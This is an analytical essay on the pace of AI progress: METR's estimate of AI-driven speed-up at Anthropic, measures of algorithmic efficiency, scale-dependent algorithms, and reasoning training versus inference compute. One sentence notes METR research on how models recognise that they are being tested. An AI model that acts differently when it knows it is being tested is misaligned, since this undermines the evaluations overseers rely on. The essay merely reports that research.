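Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Such an argument can use a common economic model in which output is a weighted product of coding and everything else. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Output rises 2.8-fold with a weight of one half and 1.7-fold with a weight of one quarter. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times the code implies eight times the research.

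Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before. This may well be wrong, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. His baseline is also 2021–2024, while METR's baseline for the speed-up is March 2024 to October 2025, so part of the rise in code happened before the period in which METR found faster progress.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates rose quickly in the months before METR's report. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less sure of this judgement because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tested abilities and risks.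 Its next estimate, for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

METR also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But METR's central figures imply that AI's added help since October 2025 makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double. In those figures, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, a gain of 0.9, and AI accounts for 80 percent of that gain, or 0.72. Without AI's added help, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6. Other causes account for the rest of the speed-up.

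AI still mostly assists human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI to speed up their own work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures on AI-run research. If that trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

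A speed-up of this size also has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands under the policy.

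### The jump at Mythos

Mythos Preview is the point on the chart that fits this view least well. Anthropic calculates that it scored 5.8 AECI points above the earlier trend, roughly five months of progress at the old rate, but attributes the gains to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above the trend.

A one-time jump raises the average for only one year. Anthropic gained about 14 points more in a year at the new rate than it would have at the old one. If the 5.8-point jump was a single event, it accounts for about two fifths of the difference.

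To see how much of the change in slope would remain, dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview as well as a change of slope. The later slope was then 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay delayed the change of slope by ten weeks, to allow for the time researchers need to benefit from a new model, the ratio was 1.69. Most of the change in slope therefore remains, but with the jump included, a forecaster would expect next year's progress to be 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate instead of 1.9. The data are too noisy to show whether the fit with the jump or the one without it is right.

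If Todd is right that an unusually large training run produced the jump, compute contributed more to it than METR's conclusion suggests. His guess could be consistent with METR's confidence about training compute in two ways. METR may have meant to rule out compute only as the explanation for the steeper slope, not for the jump. Or Mythos Preview may have been on the old compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Scale would then explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, even though Anthropic had not started scaling up faster.

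The smaller models have improved even faster since then. Without the Mythos models, the trend is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross, so one of them will have to change. One likely reason for the smaller models' faster improvement is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. But dprkay doubts that distillation explains all of it, since Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line. To the extent that distillation is responsible, the Opus models are catching up with a level Anthropic had already reached, so their rapid improvement is weaker evidence about how fast the frontier is moving.

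### A late start with reasoning training

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that reasoning training caused the speed-up at Anthropic, as it had earlier at OpenAI. Epoch AI dates the industry-wide speed-up in its own index to April 2024. If Anthropic was slow to expand reasoning training, its progress up to October 2025 would have been unusually slow, and catching up would look like a new acceleration. The later pace would then be normal for a developer still expanding its reasoning training, and it should fall again once Anthropic can't expand that training further.

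METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up, in part because Anthropic's growth rate may have been unusually low from 2023 to 2025. METR also saw how much compute went to each kind of training, so it could have noticed a shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but its findings on this aren't public. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training compute that its share may never double again.

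OpenAI's progress gives this explanation some support. OpenAI also uses AI heavily in its research, but since August 2025 its own version of the ECI has risen only 17 percent faster than the industry trend. If AI labour had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a larger effect at a rival with similar tools, unless Anthropic uses them much better.

Anthropic's record on software tasks is evidence against this. The time horizon of its best models already doubled about every 113 days between February and November 2025. Most of that period came before METR's break, and the pace is hard to explain if Anthropic had not yet benefited much from reasoning training. A late start may have lowered the earlier slope somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

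In its *Notes*, where it publishes informal research updates, METR has not answered this argument or the one about the Mythos jump. As of 16 November, the only entry since the report was about how models recognise that they are being tested.

### Gains on tests and gains in research

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Most tasks in the AECI have answers that are easy to verify, and progress on these can exceed progress in real work. In a study that METR describes in its notes, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

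Naam's critique of time horizons also rests on the gap between tests and real work. If AI systems remain as unreliable as his 16-minute horizon at 80 percent success implies, they seem unlikely to replace researchers in large numbers.

They can still save researchers a lot of time, though. Suppose that a task would take a person three hours, and that checking an AI agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. With OpenAI's March success rate of 23 percent for tasks of about this length, the average time per task is

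0.5 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.8 hours

so the agent saves hardly anything. At October's rate of 46 percent, the average falls to 2.1 hours, and the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. The agent still fails more often than it succeeds. An unreliable assistant can therefore be useful as long as its mistakes are cheap to find, so Naam's figures and a speed-up from AI assistance can both be right. The gain shrinks if checking takes longer, and it can turn into a loss if mistakes go unnoticed.

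METR could also have underestimated the speed-up. The AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effect, and some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further. As AI takes over more research tasks, progress may accelerate again.

### What is left for compute

We can combine METR's figures with the earlier example of fourfold growth in compute and threefold progress in algorithms, in which compute supplies 56 percent of the growth. If we set the old pace of progress at 1 and assume that compute contributes as much as before, the new pace divides up like this:

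| Source of progress | Before October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Better algorithms, at the old rate | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| AI help added since October 2025 | – | 0.72 |
| Other new causes | – | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The added help from AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up but only 38 percent of current progress. Compute's share falls from 56 to 29 percent, even though it contributes as much as before. These shares are illustrative, since Anthropic's true growth rates may be quite different.

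A compute slowdown would then slow progress by a smaller proportion than before. If training compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling and nothing else changed, the pace of progress would fall by 0.28 in either column, which is 28 percent of the old pace and 15 percent of the new one.

METR's conclusion also implies much faster algorithmic progress. In the example, algorithms must improve 28-fold a year instead of threefold for progress to go 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute. That is a large gain to expect from extra research labour, especially if each new idea needs experiments to test it. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result. METR also assumed the supply that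 Anthropic expects to have, so its finding doesn't cover what would happen if that supply stopped growing.

AI labour also requires chips. On dprkay's reading of a chart from OpenAI, the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use consumed about $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August, roughly twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.9 million per researcher at public prices, or $190,000 if the true cost is a tenth of the price, as dprkay assumes. Four more doublings would bring the lower figure to $3 million a year. Using tokens more efficiently could delay the point at which this becomes unaffordable, but dprkay thinks the delay might be only a few months.

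## How fast algorithms improve, and whether their gains need large scale

Extra research labour, whether human or AI, can make up for slower growth in compute only by making algorithms improve faster. Estimates of how much algorithmic progress already reduces the compute needed for a given capability range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Over three years, that would be a reduction of about 27-fold at the lower rate and more than 200,000-fold at the higher rate.

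The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some count only gains in pre-training, while others include anything that raises a finished model's test scores. Some measure how much algorithmic improvements help the most capable models, and others measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. All of them count better training data as algorithmic progress, because the records rarely let them separate the two.

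### A scaling law that shifts each year

The threefold estimate comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who collected results for over 400 language models, mostly from earlier papers. They had enough information to use 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English sentences. The estimate therefore covers only pre-training.

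They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

L = a / (N × e^(pt))^α + b / (D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, p is the yearly growth in how well algorithms use parameters, and q is the same for data. They left out the constant L₀, which they could not estimate from their data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, reaching the same loss takes e^(p+q) times less compute each year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others.

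In the preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounted for 58 percent of the doublings in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of well-known models and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the reduction in predicted loss to larger models and more data. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, that share was 93 percent.

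Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly. That would have required someone in 2014 to train an enormous model with the methods of the time, so that a later researcher could match it with a tiny one. The largest gains in the dataset are smaller than 10,000-fold.

### Two causes that rose together

Developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each with four times the compute of the last, and the models score 40, 52 and 64 on some test. Each row of this table explains those scores perfectly:

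| Points from each doubling of compute | Points a year from better algorithms | Algorithmic progress | Score of third-year algorithms with first-year compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | none | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 4-fold a year | 52 |
| 2 | 8 | 16-fold a year | 56 |

In the middle row, a year of better algorithms adds 6 points, as much as two doublings of compute, so algorithms improve fourfold a year. More models on the same trend would not help to choose between the rows, which statisticians call an identification problem. One way to choose between them, shown in the last column, is to train a model with new algorithms and old amounts of compute.

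Real data are less perfectly aligned, because researchers with small budgets publish small models every year. But Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that everyone uses the same algorithms in a given year, and these researchers may use different ones from the large developers. If people with little compute publish only when they have an unusually clever method, their small models will score almost as well as large ones. Compute will then seem to matter less than it does, and the fit will attribute too much of the long-run gain to algorithms. If the richest developers have the best algorithms, the fit will attribute too little to algorithms.

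According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill raised this objection and argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. The essay's author, who worked on the estimate, calls the objection potentially devastating. Using updated data, the essay also gives a much wider interval for the growth rate, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

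### Models that differ only in size

Families of models that differ mainly in size, like those in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's test, can supply the missing information. In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used such families to split capability into two parts:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three of Meta's model families, with four models each. It was 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, or 0.168 on average. With k known, they could calculate b for any model whose capability and compute they knew. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

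e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends heavily on the slope k. It would be 4-fold a year with the slope from Llama 2 alone, and 20-fold with the slope from Llama 3.1. A lower k raises the estimate because compute then explains less of the observed gain, which leaves more for algorithms, and because matching each remaining point takes more compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1's slope is so low. They are suspicious of it but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, they got 9-fold.

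The same calculation gives the share of progress that would remain if compute stopped growing. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on the scale used, and algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 points, a little over half. But the estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, or from about a fifth to nine tenths of the progress.

### Matching a model that already exists

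The highest estimates come from a simpler method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at how little compute was enough to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

For each of 13 score levels, the author found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute needed to reach that score. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was about 60-fold.

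The slopes for single levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that nobody's algorithms had improved tenfold in that week. The method also tends to pick out models whose compute has been underestimated, because they look like record-holders and set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Before the author corrected several such mistakes in the database, the result was around 200-fold.

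A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used compute wastefully, were responsible for the high figure. Excluding them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter still considers the method unreliable, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Yet the commenter guessed that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp after a year would take about 13 times less compute, compared with the author's estimate of 20 times less.

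Comparing two Alibaba models gives a similar rate without any fitted lines. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of its training compute, and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold fall in that time is equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year. Part of the newer model's lead comes from training it to write out long chains of reasoning, which makes it more expensive to run. But the base versions of the two models, which hadn't had that training, were about equally capable, so the newer model reached similar capability with less pre-training compute.

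| What the method compares | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Capability of frontier models, with k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Capability of the models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3–40 |
| Least compute to reach a given capability (Epoch AI's index) | 10 | 2–400 |
| Least compute to reach a given score (Artificial Analysis), median | 16 | 2–30,000 |
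| The same, weighted average | 60 | 2–30,000 |

The fourth row comes from an appendix in which Ho and colleagues used nearly the same method as MIRI and judged it unreliable. The ranges in the last two rows show the spread between score levels, not confidence intervals. The essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 3.5-fold estimate, which the essay lists as 3-fold, is among the lowest.

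### Why followers can improve faster than leaders

Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can use what the leader has made. The clearest case is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of BERT, Google's language model, with about 3 percent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only DistilBERT's own training compute is counted. But someone had to train BERT first, and no estimate in the table counts the teacher's compute as part of the student's.

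Suppose one developer trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and another distils it into a small one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with access to the large model can now reach nearly the same level of performance with about 1/33 as much compute. But the distillation doesn't help anyone reach a higher level with 10²⁵ FLOP, which progress at the frontier would require. The leading developer can gain something from distilling its own earlier models, but it has no better model to learn from.

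Synthetic data written by a stronger model gives followers a similar advantage. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main estimate as far as they could identify them, while MIRI's analysis included them. Both choices are appropriate, because an estimate of frontier progress should exclude help from stronger models, but an estimate of how quickly a capability spreads should include it.

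The two rates could also differ in the opposite direction. If extra compute achieves less and less at the frontier, a better algorithm there replaces a huge amount of compute. Catch-up figures would not include that saving until someone had paid for the larger run.

### Better data

Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since estimates that try to exclude it are still high. At 10-fold a year, algorithms would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain came from the training text. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite those pages, add synthetic text, and choose material close to the tasks they want the model to do. They also pay billions of dollars for data.

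The experimental evidence for such large gains is mixed. One large study claims that its own filtered dataset is ten times as efficient as earlier ones, but most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of three of each other. Filtering may also help less as compute budgets grow. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites work which found that filtering improves small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

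### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

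| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, the function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

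Multiplying the savings exaggerates their combined effect. In a test that replaced four components at once, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, although the separate results multiply to 3.55. An older component can do badly in an ablation simply because it doesn't fit the newer parts around it. The researchers compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T.

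They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the transformer. Combined, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. For improvements they could not test well, they took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76-fold, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

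### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent algorithms, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and old-style transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted a power law to the part of the loss that training can remove:

| Design | Reducible loss falls as |
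|---|---|
| LSTM | C^(−0.067) |
| Old-style transformer | C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | C^(−0.093) |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the newer components are worth about as much in a large run as in a small one. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind as compute grows. Setting its loss equal to the modern transformer's shows how many times more compute it needs:

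advantage of the transformer ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

C is the transformer's compute, and the advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower loss that takes a transformer about 27 times as much compute to reach.

The other scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan's recipe to compute-optimal training. The switch saves very little compute at the small budgets on which Kaplan and his colleagues tested their recipe, but it saves more as budgets grow.

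Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's recipe cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, switching to Chinchilla's recipe by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of that gain. Adding the switch to Chinchilla's recipe, the other change that depends on scale, brings the share to 88 percent. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same years might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give in a decade.

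The total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to almost 36,000. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Few people have tuned LSTMs for large runs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The conclusion that these two changes dominate is more certain than the total, because it held for every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

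They may even have underestimated how much the gains depend on scale. They treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. The studies disagree on the size of that advantage, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### What would vanish without growing compute

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose nobody had found another improvement after 2017, and developers had only trained ever larger transformers. A researcher who compared each new model with an LSTM would still have measured steady algorithmic progress, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the fitted exponents imply progress of 1.7-fold a year. A researcher who compared each model with the previous year's transformer would have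 measured none. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

Part of what researchers record as algorithmic progress would therefore disappear if compute stopped growing. Forethought estimated how large this part might be, using the higher figures in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to transformers.

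This dependence on scale means that a compute slowdown would reduce progress more. In the earlier example, compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, and halving the doublings in compute left progress at 72 percent of its old pace. If a factor of 1.7 within the threefold gain depends on growing compute, that part slows too, and progress falls to 61 percent of its old pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model also links algorithmic progress to compute, but through experiments. Scale dependence would slow progress even if researchers had all the experiment compute they wanted.

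The argument applies less well to catch-up progress. A catch-up estimate compares an old, large training run with a new, smaller one, so growing compute can't inflate it. Gains that depend on scale should look smaller in this comparison, yet catch-up estimates are the highest. Most catch-up gains must therefore come from something else, probably better data and help from stronger models.

Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute also gives direct evidence of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to an algorithmic gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, in which case some of the gain still depended on a larger training run.

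Gundlach and colleagues' evidence stops at 2023 and covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning may well depend on scale too, since a model must solve a problem at least occasionally before a grader can reward it, but nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

Whether algorithmic gains need large scale also affects how long a legal limit on training compute would remain useful. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year at every scale, then after three years a run at the cap would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves now, which is more than GPT-4 used. If most gains need larger runs, the cap would remain useful for longer. But a developer who can distil a stronger model doesn't need a larger run, so the cap would be much more effective if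 no such model existed.

### How often developers measure

Scale dependence has become an argument against a software intelligence explosion, since AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not scale up what they invent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks its effect is small. His case concerns a ratio that forecasters use to judge whether an explosion is possible:

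r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the models he discusses, progress accelerates without extra hardware if r is above 1. Anything that inflates the measured growth in efficiency also inflates the estimate of r.

Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose that mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If researchers discover it while runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they record a fourfold gain. If runs had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain would have been only 1.1-fold.

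How much less depends on how soon they measure. Suppose the saving in Davidson's example rises smoothly between the two points, and a developer adopts the method when its runs are at 10²² FLOP, where the saving is 1.8-fold. With compute tripling every year, the developer records a 1.9-fold saving if it measures after three months and 2.1-fold if it measures after a year. It records the full 4-fold only if it waits until its runs reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that measures often also updates its point of comparison. Once last quarter's algorithms include mixture-of-experts, any further benefit from scaling it up counts as compute growth, not as a new discovery.

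Davidson guesses that AI companies do measure algorithmic gains this way, every few months. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that model. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

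Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate, and with it r, by about a quarter. This matters little if r is far from 1, but Epoch AI reports estimates of r on both sides of 1. An r of 1.2 would drop to 0.9, changing the forecast from accelerating to slowing progress. The correction would be smaller if companies measured more often, but outsiders don't know how often they measure.

Davidson's reply also doesn't resolve the problem with the older public estimates. The formula behind the threefold figure uses data from eleven years in which compute grew enormously, and those data include both LSTMs and transformers. Scale dependence distorts this kind of long comparison. AI companies could settle much of the question by publishing how their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's compute, and Davidson asks them to release data of this kind.

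## Whether reasoning training and inference replace training compute

Since late 2024, developers have had two new ways to improve a language model without a larger pre-training run. They can give it more reasoning training or let it work longer on each task. Both use compute, so a developer that relies on them depends less on pre-training but may need just as many chips.

### How reasoning training works

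Reasoning training starts with a pre-trained model. The model makes several attempts at each problem, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. After many rounds, the model has learned useful habits, such as checking a step or dropping an approach that isn't working.

This can take remarkably little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, works through the example of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters. Its training had 90 rounds, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts at every problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model wrote 460 million tokens, and the 6 × N × D rule gives

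6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (4.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than a ten-thousandth of its pre-training compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP for this stage, under 1 percent of its pre-training compute. DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of its pre-training compute. Both models perform about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks.

However, Phi-4 and Llama-Nemotron make reinforcement learning appear to need less compute than it does. Their developers had first trained them on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so part of their learning relied on compute already used to train those models. DeepSeek-R1's 20 percent is probably a better guide to the compute needed when there is no stronger model to copy.

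In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reasoning training was enough for huge gains. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times as much reasoning training, and it was much better at mathematics, science and programming. On the few charts that developers have published, each tenfold increase in reasoning training adds a similar number of points to the test score. The first few tenfold increases cost almost nothing compared with pre-training.

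### The ceiling on cheap growth

Suppose that reasoning training starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, as it did from o1 to o3. It would match pre-training compute after eight months, or after ten if pre-training compute grows fourfold a year. From then on, reasoning training could grow only about as fast as total training compute. If that grows fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase in reasoning training would take 20 months instead of four.

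Reasoning training reaches the ceiling sooner when measured in money than in FLOP. Chips work less efficiently during reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, reasoning training costs as much as pre-training when it uses half as many FLOP.

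Developers could also run short of suitable problems, which have to be hard, varied and easy to grade. They may need many trial runs to find problems and graders that work, and those trials could use far more compute than the final training run. It is uncertain how much practising on mathematics and code improves a model's work on tasks with no clear right answer.

Public evidence on how close developers are to the ceiling is poor. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok 4's total training compute less than a tenth above Grok 3's. Digital Applied (2026) relays a clearer statement from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, about its model Composer 1.5. Cursor said it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from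 the previous version and used more compute after pre-training than during it. However, this is only a ratio, which is easier to reach with a small base model than with a frontier one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how they divide their compute. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning and that developers were concentrating on scaling it further. Developers apparently still had room to do so at that point.

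Epoch AI had expected compute for reasoning training to catch up with total training compute within a year or so, and thought progress might then slow. But METR's November 2026 update shows time horizons still doubling every few months. Developers may have reached that point later than expected, or they may have found better problems and training methods. Much of the improvement may also come from compute used after training.

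### Longer answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues for this last explanation in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed it was built on. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The older model's score was slightly below the line, and the gap shows how much better the newer model does with answers of the same length. The rest of its improvement comes from writing longer answers, up to 30 times as long.

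| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

An earlier analysis for Epoch AI compared the older model with the newer one when its reasoning mode was off, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to reasoning. But Ord points out that even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote answers about twice as long, so part of the gain attributed to training came from the extra length.

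A weakness of Ord's split is that it credits longer answers with gains that the model could not have made without reasoning training, since the older model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens. If he had compared the two models at the longer length, he would probably have attributed most of the gain to training. Neither training nor inference could have produced the whole gain alone.

A developer pays for training compute once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference compute with every answer. If each answer is 30 times longer, total inference compute exceeds training compute after a thirtieth as many answers.

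Ord also argues that reasoning training gives poor returns on compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his calculation, which uses two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reasoning training raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in reasoning training therefore added about half as much to the score, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the training compute.

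Epoch AI accepts that developers can often raise scores more efficiently with longer answers than with more reasoning training, at least on tasks the model can already do. But it gives the 10,000-fold figure little weight because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few points, and OpenAI had no strong reason to train efficiently while reasoning training was still so small. In one set of smaller experiments, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. If the same were true of frontier models, the 10,000-fold figure would fall to about 100-fold, and the gap Ord describes between the two kinds of scaling would disappear.

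### The cost of an hour of work

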